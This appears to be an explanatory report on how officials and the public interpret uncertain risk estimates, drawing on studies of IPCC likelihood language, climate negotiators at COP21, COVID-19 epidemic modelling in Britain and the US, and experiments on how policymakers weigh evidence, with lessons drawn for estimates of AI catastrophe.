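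A much larger study in 17 languages produced almost 11,000 usable responses. Most readers took "very likely" to mean around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) shows that numbers helped most with the extreme terms. They roughly doubled the share of answers that matched the IPCC's meaning, from about 16% to 32% for "very unlikely" and from 19% to 37% for "very likely", but most answers were still wrong.

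Some readers who answered 70% just after reading "greater than 90%" may have given their own opinion of the claim instead of the intended meaning. The evidence for this is mixed. In the 2009 study, people's views on climate change did not consistently predict their answers, but a later study by Budescu's group found that ideology and party made a difference.

This kind of misreading exaggerates small risks. Someone who hears that an AI catastrophe is "very unlikely" may think the chance is one in three when the speaker meant one in twenty.

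Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, tried basing the scale on how readers understood its terms. They asked Americans what four of the terms meant to them, and set each boundary at the probability where one term began to fit better than the next. The better of their two methods started "very likely" at 75% instead of 90%, and ended "very unlikely" at 15% instead of 10%. The new ranges matched 50% of answers from British readers and 45% from Australians, compared with 27% and 25% for the IPCC's ranges.

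The same method worked for intelligence analysts. Ho and colleagues built a scale from the answers of 34 Canadian analysts and tested it on 27 British ones. The scale matched 79% of the British analysts' readings, while the official American and British scales matched 53% and 56%. On average, the Canadians gave 23% as the best number for "remote chance", slightly higher than their number for "very unlikely".

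Part of the improvement at the extremes occurs simply because an estimate is more likely to fall within a wider range. A wider range also gives the reader less information, which matters little for a heatwave but a great deal for a rare catastrophe.

### An experiment at the Paris conference

*COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts* (Bosetti, Weber and colleagues, 2017) tested officials, whereas Budescu's readers were members of the public. The researchers interviewed 217 policymakers from more than 100 countries at COP21, the 2015 conference that produced the Paris Agreement. About half were negotiators, including eight heads of delegation.

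Interviewers asked the policymakers to assume that countries would carry out their current emissions pledges, and then to give the probability that the world would warm by less than 2°C, 2–3°C, 3–4°C or more than 4°C by 2100. The median answer for less than 2°C was 8%. The policymakers were interviewed at a conference that agreed to aim for "well below 2°C". Only 18% of respondents gave four probabilities that added up to 100%, so the researchers rescaled the answers.

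Next, interviewers described a path on which global emissions stayed roughly constant for the rest of the century, and showed how much warming 30 climate models projected for it. They asked participants to give the four probabilities again, assuming emissions followed that path. In 2016 the researchers repeated the main parts of the experiment with 140 European MBA students (113 according to the paper's methods section) who had spent months preparing to play negotiators in a simulation.

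About 19% of the policymakers adopted the models' forecasts almost exactly, 61% moved towards them and 18% did not move at all. The students started with similar views but ended up closer to the forecasts, and 25% adopted them almost exactly.

One way to describe these responses is by how much weight a person gives the forecast. Suppose a negotiator initially thinks 2–3°C of warming has a 20% chance, the models imply 80%, and the negotiator then answers 40%. The negotiator has moved 20 of the 60 percentage points towards the models, so the forecast gets a weight of one third and the negotiator's original estimate two thirds. A rough calculation from the average distances that Bosetti and colleagues report gives the forecast about the same weight for the policymakers as a group.

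An official who initially put the probability of AI catastrophe at 0.1% and gave one-third weight to a panel's estimate of 10% would end up at 3.4%, still above the 1% threshold for the safety measure. The official would stay below the threshold only by giving the panel's estimate a weight of less than about 9%. This is possible, since officials may find AI experts less convincing than a set of 30 climate models.

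Bosetti and colleagues argue that respondents without special knowledge of the models should simply have adopted the forecasts, but that standard is too strict. As Kopp and colleagues explain, the IPCC judged in 2013 that the central 90% of model results had only about a two-thirds chance of containing the actual outcome, because the models could be wrong in ways that the spread of their results did not show. A policymaker who thought extreme outcomes more likely than the models implied was reasoning as the IPCC did, though that reasoning does not justify ignoring the forecasts altogether.

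The researchers also tested three ways of presenting the models' results. The first was a box covering the central 90% of results, with a line at the mean. The second added dots for the models outside the box, and the third had a dot for every model. Policymakers who saw every model were more likely to move their estimates closer to the forecasts, while the format made no difference to the students. The effect on policymakers was statistically significant on only one of the researchers' measures, so the evidence for it is weak.

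Policymakers rated the three formats about equally credible, at 4.6, 4.5 and 4.8 out of 7. Asking officials if they find an estimate credible may therefore be a poor way to learn whether it will change their minds.

Showing every estimate might not have the same effect with AI. AI researchers' estimates of existential risk vary so widely that an official who saw them all might feel free to keep their original view.

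### Why policymakers held on to their own views

Policymakers may have moved less than students because they were more confident in their own judgment. They rated their confidence in their first answers at a median of 5 out of 7, compared with 4 for the students. Among policymakers who were not negotiators, the more confident ones ended up further from the forecasts. But confidence cannot explain why negotiators resisted the forecasts most, because they were no more confident than the other policymakers and their confidence had no clear effect on how close they came to the forecasts.

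The results give little support to the idea that negotiators avoided answers that conflicted with their country's position, though negotiating positions may have had some influence. If negotiators had avoided such answers, their first answers would probably have reflected their country's position too, but these were much the same as other policymakers' answers. Negotiators from emerging economies, large emitters and countries vulnerable to climate change were also no further from the forecasts than other policymakers from those countries.

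The second question was about warming if emissions stayed roughly constant, but some respondents who expected emissions to rise may have given the chance of each amount of warming in the future they expected. They would then look stubborn even if they fully accepted the models. People who follow emissions policy closely would be especially prone to this mistake, which could be why students revised their estimates more than negotiators did. Bosetti and colleagues could not rule this out. They could have tested it by asking how likely each person thought the emissions path was, and checking whether those who doubted it had revised their estimates least.

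Estimates of AI catastrophe can cause the same confusion. Jacob Coxon's estimate assumed "the current path". A New York City Council member who expected strict regulation could have had a much lower number in mind without disagreeing with him.

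## Epidemic models and government decisions during COVID-19

On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson's team of epidemiologists at Imperial College London published projections of how many people COVID-19 could kill in Great Britain and the United States. Britain went into lockdown a week later. The team's best-known British figure, 510,000 deaths, was conditional on nobody doing anything about the virus, just as Coxon's estimate was conditional on "the current path".

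### What Report 9 calculated

In *Report 9*, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) adapted a simulation they had built for influenza. It places imaginary people in realistic households, schools and workplaces, and infection passes between them. In the simulation, about a third of transmission happens at home, a third at school or work, and a third elsewhere.

The team assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others, based on how fast the epidemic had grown in Wuhan. They estimated from Chinese cases that 0.9% of infected people in Britain would die. With no controls and no change in behaviour, 81% of the population would catch the virus, and about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. These totals left out extra deaths from hospitals running out of beds.

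A reader can nearly reproduce the British figure without a simulation by multiplying 65 million people by 81% and then by the 0.9% fatality rate, which gives about 474,000 deaths. The fatality rate was the more uncertain input. Its range of 0.4% to 1.4% implies about 210,000 to 740,000 deaths, while the team's total ranged only from 410,000 to 550,000 when the number of people each case infects was varied from 2.0 to 2.6.

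The simulation was more useful for comparing policies such as mitigation and suppression. Mitigation meant slowing the epidemic without stopping it, while suppression meant shrinking it by reducing the average number of people each case infected to below one.

| Policy | Deaths in Great Britain | Peak demand for intensive-care beds (capacity about 5,000) |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 510,000 | 180,000 |
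| Mitigation: isolate cases, quarantine their households, distance the over-70s | About 250,000 | At least 8 times capacity |
| Suppression: isolate cases, quarantine households, distance everyone | 85,000–98,000 | 9,700–11,000 |
| Suppression: isolate cases, distance everyone, close schools and universities | 12,000–53,000 | 1,200–5,700 |
| Suppression: all four measures | 8,700–39,000 | 1,200–4,900 |

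The suppression figures cover two years and vary with the number of intensive-care cases at which the government tells everyone to keep their distance. This distancing would have to be in force for at least two thirds of the time.

None of these figures was a forecast, because a forecast would have required guessing what the government and the public would do. Ferguson and colleagues called the no-action case unlikely and expected people to change their behaviour without being ordered to. But they also wrote that they "would predict approximately 510,000 deaths", which a hurried reader could easily mistake for a forecast.

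Critics who call the report alarmist usually cite its projection of 510,000 deaths, but its projections for suppression were too low. More than 150,000 people in Britain died of COVID-19 in the first two years, several times the number projected under the strictest policies. This comparison is also an imperfect test of the model, because Britain relaxed its restrictions, brought them back late, and then faced variants that spread faster than the original virus.

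### What was already changing in Britain

According to *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2023), the government began to change course before Report 9, which is often remembered as the shock that caused the change. On 25 February, Ferguson's team gave the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advises ministers in a crisis, a paper that included measures strong enough to suppress the epidemic. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, worried that these measures would only push the epidemic into the winter, when hospitals are busiest. For the next two weeks, SAGE therefore asked for modelling of ways to flatten the peak.

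Flattening a peak requires careful timing, since measures that start too early or work too well lead to a second wave later. The BBC reported that advisers later admitted they had been wrong to think the government could apply measures so precisely.

On 3 March, Imperial and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine presented similar projections of deaths and hospital demand. A summary paper warned that in the worst case, demand would "greatly exceed supply" however well the measures then under discussion worked. But Ferguson thought officials were treating the projected outcomes as unlikely. On 10 March he asked the Downing Street staff at SAGE if they knew what an epidemic with 4,000 to 6,000 deaths a day would feel like.

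Three days later he asked the health service's representatives whether it could cope with any of the mitigation scenarios. They said no, which he had never heard them say at SAGE before. Evidence from Italy and Britain had just doubled the estimate of intensive-care demand. On 14 March the government's scientific advisers asked Imperial for slides comparing mitigation with suppression, and Ferguson believes senior ministers saw them the next morning. That day Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, messaged Boris Johnson about a "Plan B" to "stop NHS collapse", according to the Saudi Gazette. Report 9 came out a day later.

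Ferguson has a reason to play down his report's influence, because opponents of lockdown blamed him for the policy. But Cummings's message supports his account of the timing. The published report came too late to start the change of strategy, although the same team's unpublished numbers helped to start it.

Officials had frightening projections for about two weeks before they acted on them, but they lacked a threshold for action. Once the health service admitted that it could not treat the patients expected in any mitigation scenario, the exact death toll mattered much less. Projected demand was eight times capacity, so hospitals would have had to turn patients away even if the projection was four times too high.

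Ferguson's reticence may have slowed the government's move to suppression. He never spoke to a minister during the pandemic, and he believes scientists should advise on the effects of policies without campaigning for one. His colleague Steven Riley disagreed and argued for suppression in a paper that government modellers discussed on 11 March. Ferguson did not press for suppression before 13 March, partly because he doubted a country could endure it until a vaccine arrived.

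### How Washington used the figures

On 16 March, the White House asked Americans to avoid gatherings of more than ten people for 15 days. Deborah Birx, who coordinated its coronavirus task force, told reporters the same day that new results from a British modelling group had shaped the advice. The White House also had other reasons to act, since Italian hospitals were overflowing and several states had already closed their schools.

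On 31 March, Birx showed a chart projecting 1.5 to 2.2 million American deaths without countermeasures and 100,000 to 240,000 with them. The 2.2 million matched Report 9's no-action figure. President Trump later cited it repeatedly as the disaster his policies had prevented. This made his record look better than it was, because even without federal guidelines, governors would have closed schools and frightened people would have stayed at home. American deaths passed 240,000 that November, after most states had relaxed their restrictions.

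### One statement from several models

British ministers rarely saw a single team's results in isolation. A subgroup of SAGE called SPI-M-O compared models from Imperial, the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, Warwick, Exeter and elsewhere, and wrote a consensus statement. Angela McLean, who became its co-chair, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that she listened "very carefully" to make sure each statement reflected the discussion. For some quantities, such as the number of people each case was infecting, statisticians combined the teams' estimates into a single range. SAGE then combined the modellers' conclusions with those of other disciplines, and its secretariat recorded one agreed view in the minutes. Government officials could attend as observers and challenge the wording, but it did not need the line-by-line government approval that IPCC summaries require.

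*Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), a report on how the four governments of the UK made decisions, concluded that the consensus approach had worked on balance. Baroness Hallett, a former judge, chairs the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic. One co-chair estimated that reaching a consensus caused a delay of at most two days. Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, told Hallett he thought that without a consensus, ministers who heard several opinions would ask which one to listen to and end up deciding on one person's view.

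Mark Woolhouse, an Edinburgh epidemiologist who took part in SPI-M-O, thought SAGE put too much emphasis on consensus and gave ministers too few options. Whitty replied that he and Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, described the range of opinion when they briefed the prime minister. He added that officials could attend SAGE and hear the arguments, but both the briefings and the meetings helped only the people present. A closing submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) denied that the process required anyone to suppress dissent. That may be true, but minutes can still omit views that nobody tried to suppress.

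On 3 March, SAGE advised in its minutes that the fatality rate was likely to be lower than the 1% in the government's worst case. Ferguson disagreed and said so at several meetings, but a minister who read only the minutes would not have known that a leading modeller considered the worst case the likely one. Later studies put the rate in Britain's first wave at about 1%.

Agreement between models did not always add much evidence either. The London School's projections broadly matched Imperial's, which was a good check on the calculations. But no model that SPI-M-O used before 23 March explicitly represented care homes, where many of the most vulnerable people lived, so the teams could agree while missing the same danger. Leon Danon, a modeller at Bristol, told Hallett that Imperial and the London School dominated the group and that this made the advice less robust.

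The modellers also guessed at what ministers would accept. John Edmunds of the London School said SPI-M-O had been slow to model lockdowns in detail because he wasn't sure that such radical measures were politically acceptable. This left ministers with little analysis of the policy they would soon adopt. AI experts could make the same mistake by giving conditional estimates only for laws they think could pass.

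Hallett recommended that future minutes state how confident the group is and explain what is uncertain. SAGE had rated its confidence only occasionally in 2020, and Whitty said it should have done so from the beginning.

### The reasonable worst case

The 1% fatality rate came from a "reasonable worst case", a standard tool of British emergency planning. Hallett defines this as the worst that could realistically happen if nobody took countermeasures. Planners attach no probability to it and use it to work out how many beds, protective gowns or mortuary places they might need.

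Officials can misread a "worst case" label in two ways. In early March 2020, the label seems to have made a likely fatality rate look remote. Later that year, people read worst cases as predictions.

The worst case makes a poor prediction because of how modellers chose it. In July, SPI-M-O's *Planning and reasonable worst-case scenarios* (2020) compared three models of the coming winter. SPI-M-O picked Imperial's more pessimistic model because it showed the planned measures failing to control a second wave and hospitals staying under pressure for a long time. This scenario included countermeasures, so it did not quite fit Hallett's definition. Choosing the most pessimistic model makes sense for testing whether hospitals could cope, but a minister cannot learn from it whether that outcome has a 2% or a 40% chance.

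A worst-case scenario can also describe the wrong disaster. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1* (2024) sets out the worst cases from official risk assessments in 2014, 2016 and 2019. Planners had concentrated on influenza, and the Inquiry found the country ill prepared for COVID-19. Its later recommendations, reproduced in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), include planning for several scenarios.

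### The slides of 31 October 2020

On 31 October 2020, Vallance and Whitty presented slides just before Johnson announced a second lockdown for England. One chart compared several models of what might happen without new restrictions, and the highest curve reached about 4,000 deaths a day in December. Another chart projected deaths over the following six weeks.

The 4,000 figure came from a model run that was about three weeks old. Carl Heneghan, an Oxford professor who was sceptical of lockdowns and whom Johnson had consulted in September, pointed out that the curve was already far too high for the start of November. His criticism was fair, because the second lockdown did not begin until 5 November and so could not explain the gap between projected and actual deaths. The government later reissued the six-week chart and cut its upper limit for early December from about 1,500 deaths a day to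 1,000.

The Office for Statistics Regulation, the official regulator of government statistics, objected to how ministers and advisers had presented the evidence. It noted in *Why trust and transparency are vital in a pandemic* that the sources for the slides had appeared three days after the slides. Johnson had also referred to the reasonable worst case, although the government had not shared that model's data and assumptions. The regulator wanted governments to publish a model's results, methods and main assumptions as soon as they cited it in public.

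In *Transparency of data and information related to COVID-19*, Vallance (2020) replied that SAGE had already published more than 400 items and that his office could not always release data it did not own. This reasonably explained the delay but did not address the missing assumptions. Lord Bethell, a health minister, called the regulator "100% right" in the House of Lords (Parallel Parliament, 2020).

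Publishing the assumptions on 31 October would have let critics find the out-of-date run just as quickly, but it would also have let the government say that the run was old and that the case for lockdown did not depend on it. The general warning that autumn was sound, but ministers had defended it with one of the weakest numbers available. By January 2021, after a faster-spreading variant took hold, more than 1,200 people a day were dying.

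The modellers took much of the blame. Hallett reports that newspapers and politicians attacked them when events did not match "predictions" they had never made. Ferguson told her that critics called them "relentlessly over-pessimistic doom-mongers".

### What ministers understood

Hallett found that ministers failed to grasp the difference between a forecast, which predicts what will happen, and a scenario, which describes what would happen under given assumptions. In his 2020 diary, Vallance described Johnson as "clearly bamboozled" at one meeting and struggling with doubling times at another. The difficulty with doubling times was serious because a minister who doesn't understand them will think that a week's delay does little harm. If infections double every five days, waiting a week multiplies them by about 2.6.

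Johnson was not unusual among ministers. Helen MacNamara, then the deputy cabinet secretary, said many of them lacked confidence with technical material. McLean briefed journalists, SPI-M-O wrote explanatory papers, and two modellers joined the government's COVID-19 taskforce part-time, but misunderstandings continued. Hallett recommended a short course on modelling for ministers and officials at the start of an emergency. Training could help, though Vallance recalled having to explain the same ideas many times.

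Ministers also had epidemic projections, but the Treasury did not estimate how a lockdown, or avoiding one, would affect jobs or output. In a September 2020 paper, the Treasury told the chancellor to "push back strongly" against a short lockdown. It called the economic effects catastrophic but did not analyse the damage from a larger epidemic.

An official can understand an estimate and find it credible, yet still decide that acting on it is too unpopular or expensive. In *The UK Covid Inquiry has laid bare*, Pagel recounts that Edmunds testified that the failure to control the second wave was not due to a lack of knowledge, and said "We let this second wave happen". McLean could not understand why ministers had not acted on advice that showed what was coming.

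Ministers said they were "following the science", or words to that effect, at 15 of 30 press conferences in the first month. Hallett criticized the phrase for hiding the choices politicians had made and for implying that scientists all agreed. In March 2026 the UK government accepted that its predecessors had failed to turn scientific advice into coherent policy in an open and methodical way.

### When a warning changes the outcome

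When a government acts to prevent a disaster, the outcome cannot show who was right about the risk of doing nothing. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of disaster at 50% without a certain measure and 5% with it, while another puts it at 5% either way. If the government takes the measure, both advisers expect the same 5% risk, so the outcome favours neither of them, whether or not a disaster occurs. Yet if none occurs, the first adviser's warning looks like a false alarm.

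An official can still learn something about the no-action estimate by checking its inputs. The fatality rate in Report 9, which accounts for much of the estimate of 510,000 deaths, held up well. An official can also compare the model's projections with what happened before the measure could take effect. Ferguson and colleagues put the delay between new restrictions and a visible change in hospital cases at two to three weeks, so admissions in the first fortnight of a lockdown mostly reflect earlier infections. A badly wrong projection for the period before a measure takes effect is fair evidence against the model. The highest October curve was badly wrong for the weeks before the second lockdown.

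Death rates in other countries also help test the no-action projection, although every country took some action. Critics of Report 9 point to Sweden, which avoided a full lockdown and had a death rate far below the projected 0.8%. But Sweden banned large gatherings, and many Swedes kept their distance voluntarily. Ferguson points to Bulgaria, which had largely lifted its restrictions by autumn 2020 and did not significantly tighten them again. About 0.25% of its population died in November and December, and another 0.2% the following spring. Bulgaria's figures make a loss on the scale of the 510,000 deaths projected for Britain more plausible than Sweden's do, though they do not prove it would have happened.

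Even the Inquiry's best-known conclusion depends on a model, because nobody can observe what an earlier lockdown would have done. *Covid Inquiry* (Dunton, 2025) reports the Inquiry's finding that locking down on 16 March instead of 23 March would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England's first wave. Hallett also argues in *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance* that faster action might have made a lockdown shorter or unnecessary. Someone who rejects Report 9 because its main figure is untestable should be equally cautious about the 23,000 estimate.

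A strict AI law would raise the same problem. If no catastrophe occurred, supporters would credit the law and opponents would say the danger had never existed. Forecasters could reduce the confusion by recording in advance which events they expect with and without the law, including some that would occur before it took effect.

### The Omicron scenarios

The Omicron wave was a fairer test of the models, because the government in England mostly did what the modellers had assumed. In December 2021 the London School projected between 24,700 and 74,900 deaths in England by the end of April if ministers kept to "Plan B", which included masks and working from home. A week later SPI-M-O reported scenarios in which hospital admissions peaked at 3,000 to 10,000 a day and deaths at 600 to 6,000 a day. Ministers added no further restrictions. Admissions peaked at a little over 2,000 a day, and deaths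 at under 300.

More than 30,000 people died across the UK between November 2021 and June 2022, according to the Inquiry's summary, which East Devon Watch reproduces. That total covers three more nations and three more months than the London School's range, so England's deaths were probably somewhat below the low end of that range.

The projections were too high mainly because the modellers assumed Omicron was as severe as the previous variant, but it was milder. Early data from South Africa had suggested it was milder, but the population there was younger and many people had already been infected. The health service also sped up booster vaccinations, and many people saw fewer friends before Christmas.

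Fraser Nelson, who edited The Spectator, asked Graham Medley, SPI-M-O's co-chair, why the scenarios had not included a milder variant. Medley replied that modellers generally modelled what the government asked for, and that decision-makers were mostly interested in situations that required a decision. This approach works well for planning hospital capacity but poorly for deciding on a lockdown, because ministers who see only the scenarios that call for action cannot weigh the chance that waiting would do no harm.

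Ministers who doubted the scenarios saw a better outcome than the modellers had projected. This isn't strong evidence that they judged the risk well, because Omicron could have been more severe. The Inquiry concluded that all four governments took a risk in the second half of 2021.

### What forecast hubs measured

During the pandemic, researchers in the United States and Europe set up hubs that collected projections from many teams in the same format and scored them against what happened. Cramer, Ray and colleagues reported in 2022 that the American hub's combined forecast of deaths was more consistently accurate than any single model. Forecast errors were three to five times larger at 20 weeks than at one week. In Europe, Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues found in 2023 that the combined forecast beat 91% of the individual models on deaths and 83% on cases.

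These results favour SPI-M-O's practice of combining models over relying on the most famous team. But they concern forecasts a few weeks ahead, whereas the decisions of March 2020 depended on projections covering many months.

A separate American hub made those longer conditional projections. Its organizers defined several scenarios in advance, for example with fast or slow vaccination, and asked every team to project each one. In 2023, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues separately evaluated how closely each scenario's assumptions matched events and how accurate the projections were while they did. While the assumptions held, the combined projection was more reliable than any single model, and its stated ranges contained the outcome about as often as they should have. The assumptions stayed close to reality for an average of 22 weeks, until a new variant made them obsolete.

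This is a much fairer way to score a conditional projection than comparing its worst-case curve with the final death toll. It also distinguishes a modeller who misunderstood the disease from one who did not foresee a new variant. Forecasters could score conditional estimates about AI this way over periods of months if they first wrote down their assumptions about policy and technology. If those assumptions failed as quickly as the ones about COVID-19 did, an estimate that runs to 2050 would cover a period many times longer than its assumptions held.

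## How officials weigh studies by source, method and sample size

Senators began work on a bill after Jacob Coxon's warning reached Congress, but nobody can tell whether his inside knowledge, his lost equity or the warning's 150 million views influenced them. Researchers can separate the effects of such cues with experiments in which they show similar officials the same evidence, change one feature at random, such as the number of people in a study, and compare the responses. Most of these experiments concern social programmes whose effects researchers can measure, so they are an imperfect guide to how officials judge estimates of AI catastrophe.

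### How far one finding moves an official

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, recruited 764 Brazilian municipal officials, about half of them mayors, at conferences in 2017 and 2018. Each official guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. Each also had 100 tickets for a lottery whose prize was a trip to the United States, and could then give some up to learn the results of a real trial. They offered 45 tickets on average, worth roughly $36.

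Officials who saw a result gave it about one third of the weight and their own first guess two thirds, much like the policymakers at the Paris climate conference. They gave the first study they saw a weight of 37% and the second 26%. That is almost the same drop as in the standard calculation, where someone who gives one study 37% should give a second study of equal quality about 27%, because they already know more by then.

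Individual officials varied a great deal. About 28% did not change their estimates, 15% moved away from the result, and 13% overshot it. Some of this variation comes from the survey, which accepted answers only in coarse steps, hiding small changes and exaggerating others.

Hjort and colleagues also tested whether evidence changes policy. They randomly chose 881 of the 1,818 mayors at a 2016 conference and invited them to a 45-minute session about trials of letters reminding people to pay their taxes. About 38% came. When the researchers followed up 15 to 24 months later, 32% of municipalities in the control group had sent such letters, and attending the session had raised the chance of sending them by about 10 percentage points.

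That estimate is rough, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 20 points. The mayors might also have responded just as well to a recommendation alone. A trusted association of municipalities hosted the session and well-known universities helped organize it, but Hjort and colleagues did not test whether a less trusted source would have persuaded fewer mayors.

### Sample size and method

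Two of the trials that the Brazilian officials could buy had about 130 participants each, and the other two had 1,420 and 4,667. Officials offered 9% more for the larger trials and gave them more weight, but probably not enough. Suppose an official gives a trial of 130 people a weight of 30%. If precision depends only on sample size, a trial of 1,420 should get about 82%. The officials' responses imply about 44%. Hjort and colleagues could not tell whether officials trusted the large trials too little or the small ones too much.

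A newer American experiment found even less interest in the quality of evidence. *What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) surveyed 1,713 city and county employees in November 2025. Each employee compared pairs of imaginary programmes on housing, crime or staff burnout and chose which, if either, to recommend. Tables described each programme by 15 features, which varied at random.

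| Change in the description | Change in the chance of a recommendation |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of none | +28 points |
| Favourable political conditions instead of unfavourable | +8.9 |
| Lower cost instead of higher | +5.7 |
| Statistically significant result instead of an insignificant one | +4.2 |
| 5,000 participants instead of 20 | +3.2 |
| Randomized experiment instead of a focus group | +2.2 (could be chance) |

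A city can use a focus group to learn what tenants thought of a programme, but it is a very poor way to find out whether the programme prevented evictions. Yet when the reported effect was large, participants' support was about as high whether the evidence came from a focus group or a randomized experiment. They also rated the research behind a programme as sounder when the reported effect was large, a mistake that Spohn and colleagues call a halo effect.

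Only 0.7% of the people emailed about the survey took part, and only 2.5% of participants were elected officials. People who answer a long survey about evidence are probably more interested in evidence than their colleagues are, so the low response rate may have made officials look more careful than they are.

The Brazilian officials may have paid more attention to sample size because Hjort and colleagues described each trial only by its location and number of participants, while the Americans had 15 features to consider. Nakajima (2021), in *Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers*, found that American education officials also preferred larger studies, as well as studies from places like their own.

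### Two studies with the same estimate

*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) tested whether people respond properly to the margin of error around a result. The 400 participants came mostly from World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were aid staff or researchers. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a hypothetical programme on school enrolment, then revised them after seeing two invented results. Some participants saw no margins of error, and the others saw margins chosen at random, either 2 or 3 percentage points each way.

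Suppose an official expects a programme to raise enrolment by 2 points and is 95% sure that the effect is between –0.3 and 4.3 points. This official is about as certain as the typical participant was. A study then finds an effect of 5 points. The right weight for the study is the variance of the official's belief (1.41) divided by the sum of that variance and the study's. If the margins are 95% intervals, the study's variance is 1.04 with a margin of 2 points and 2.34 with a margin of 3, so the right weight drops by 0.20, from 0.58 to 0.38.

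Vivalt and Coville's main estimate is that participants' weights fell by 0.12 less than they should have when the margin widened. The official's weight would then drop by only 0.08. The table assumes that the official gives the more precise study exactly the right weight.

| | 5 points, give or take 2 | 5 points, give or take 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct weight on the study | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Correct new estimate | 3.7 points | 3.1 points |
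| Typical official's weight | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Typical official's new estimate | 3.7 points | 3.5 points |

Vivalt and Coville's evidence for this neglect is not strong, because the effect was statistically clear in only one of their three analyses. The Brazilian officials' weak response to sample size makes the neglect more believable. But participants did take some account of uncertainty. In one exercise, 308 of them divided a sum of money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that one person's choices would be carried out. Those who saw wide margins gave 8 percentage points less of the total to cash transfers and 6 points more to research.

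For AI, this kind of neglect would matter most with estimates that deserve very little weight. The official in the earlier example starts at 0.1% and hears an estimate of 10%. If the estimate is only a guess that deserves a weight of 5%, the official should move to 0.6%, below the 1% threshold for the safety measure. An official who gives it a weight of 15% moves to 1.6% and supports the measure.

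Participants also gave more weight to results that were better than they expected, though again only some of the analyses showed this clearly. Hjort and colleagues looked for the same bias among Brazilian officials and did not find it. If the bias exists and applies to AI, officials would give more weight to experts who give low probabilities of catastrophe.

### Local experts and local evidence

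Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024), in *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, came closer to testing the effect of a source. They asked 172 government policymakers and aid staff to choose between pairs of imaginary programmes to raise school enrolment. The descriptions varied in effect size, margin of error, research method, study location, and whether a local expert recommended the programme.

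In the later version of the paper, Vivalt and colleagues report that policymakers would accept an effect on enrolment 5.0 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended the programme. The median effect of 36 real cash transfer programmes on enrolment was 5.1 points, so the recommendation was worth about as much to policymakers as the full effect of a typical programme. The estimate is imprecise, since the 2024 draft's figure of 5.4 points had a margin of error of about 6 points either way.

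Policymakers valued an evaluation from their own country about as highly as the expert's recommendation. They did not value a study from a neighbouring country much more than one from another continent. Similarly, the Brazilian officials were indifferent between trials in the United States and trials in Colombia or Jamaica. Policymakers also showed no clear preference for a margin of error of 1 point over one of 10, although an effect of "5 points, give or take 10" could mean that a programme keeps children out of school.

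Relying on a local expert can be sensible, because the expert may know that a programme will fail for reasons no foreign trial could reveal. But participants learned nothing about the expert's identity, reasoning or track record. The evidence on how well local experts predict programmes' effects is also mixed.

No country has a local trial of AI catastrophe to consult, so officials may rely even more on advisers they know. Many of the best-known estimates come from people at American companies. A government elsewhere might take a 10% estimate more seriously when its own scientific adviser repeats it, even if the adviser has not checked the reasoning.

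### Helping officials notice the size of an effect

Effect size had more influence than any other feature in the experiment by Spohn and colleagues, but officials can still respond too little to differences between effects. In an experiment described in the World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?*, Toma and Bell measured how much more officials value a programme when it achieves more. The elasticity was 0.33, so officials valued a programme with twice the impact only about 26% more. Members of the American public were less responsive, with an elasticity of 0.21. Officials who reported more experience with evaluation were no more responsive than other officials.

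Toma and Bell tried two aids, one that showed programmes side by side and one that combined several features of their impact into a single figure. The aids raised the elasticity of officials' valuations with respect to impact by 0.20, so that officials valued a programme with twice the impact about 44% more. That is still well short of double, though an official could have good reasons to care about things other than impact.

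If officials judged AI policy the same way without help, a law that removed ten times as much risk as another would seem only about twice as valuable. Showing them the two laws side by side would be an easy way to reduce that error.

### Political motives

Hjort and colleagues found that officials gave somewhat less weight to results that pushed them further in the direction they already leaned, which is the opposite of confirmation bias. Mayors who would face another election responded no differently from those who could not run again. These results concern evidence about preschools, and officials may still read evidence selectively on subjects that divide the parties.

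Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes an experiment on more divisive subjects, including rent control and "stand your ground" self-defence laws. The experiment randomly assigned 232 elected American local officials to see strong or weak evidence on two of four policies. Strong evidence, from several large studies, raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, while small studies and anecdotes barely changed it. Because the evidence came from real sources, the strong and weak messages differed in content as well as quality, which may explain some of the gap.

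Ideology affected how officials rated the evidence on two of the four policies. Conservatives were more likely than others to find weak evidence on rent control convincing, but the difference disappeared when the evidence was strong. On cash transfers, conservatives were less persuaded even by strong evidence.

But Christensen and Moynihan, whom Spohn and colleagues cite, concluded in 2024 that politicians resist attempts to correct motivated reasoning more than the general public does. Local officials deciding on rent control also face less national attention than members of Congress. The experiments give good reason to think that many officials will revise their views on AI risk before their party has taken a side, but they are a poor guide to how a Republican senator would read a new estimate after President Trump called the warnings a hoax.

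Some resistance has nothing to do with how officials read evidence, so a better estimate of the risk would not remove it. The employees Spohn and colleagues surveyed were less likely to recommend a programme when the city council opposed it, which is reasonable for people who need the council's votes.

### Estimates with no trial behind them

Officials who hardly distinguish a randomized experiment from a focus group are unlikely to give an estimate of AI catastrophe more weight just because it is labeled "expert elicitation". Someone would have to explain to them why the procedure makes the number more trustworthy than a chief executive's guess.

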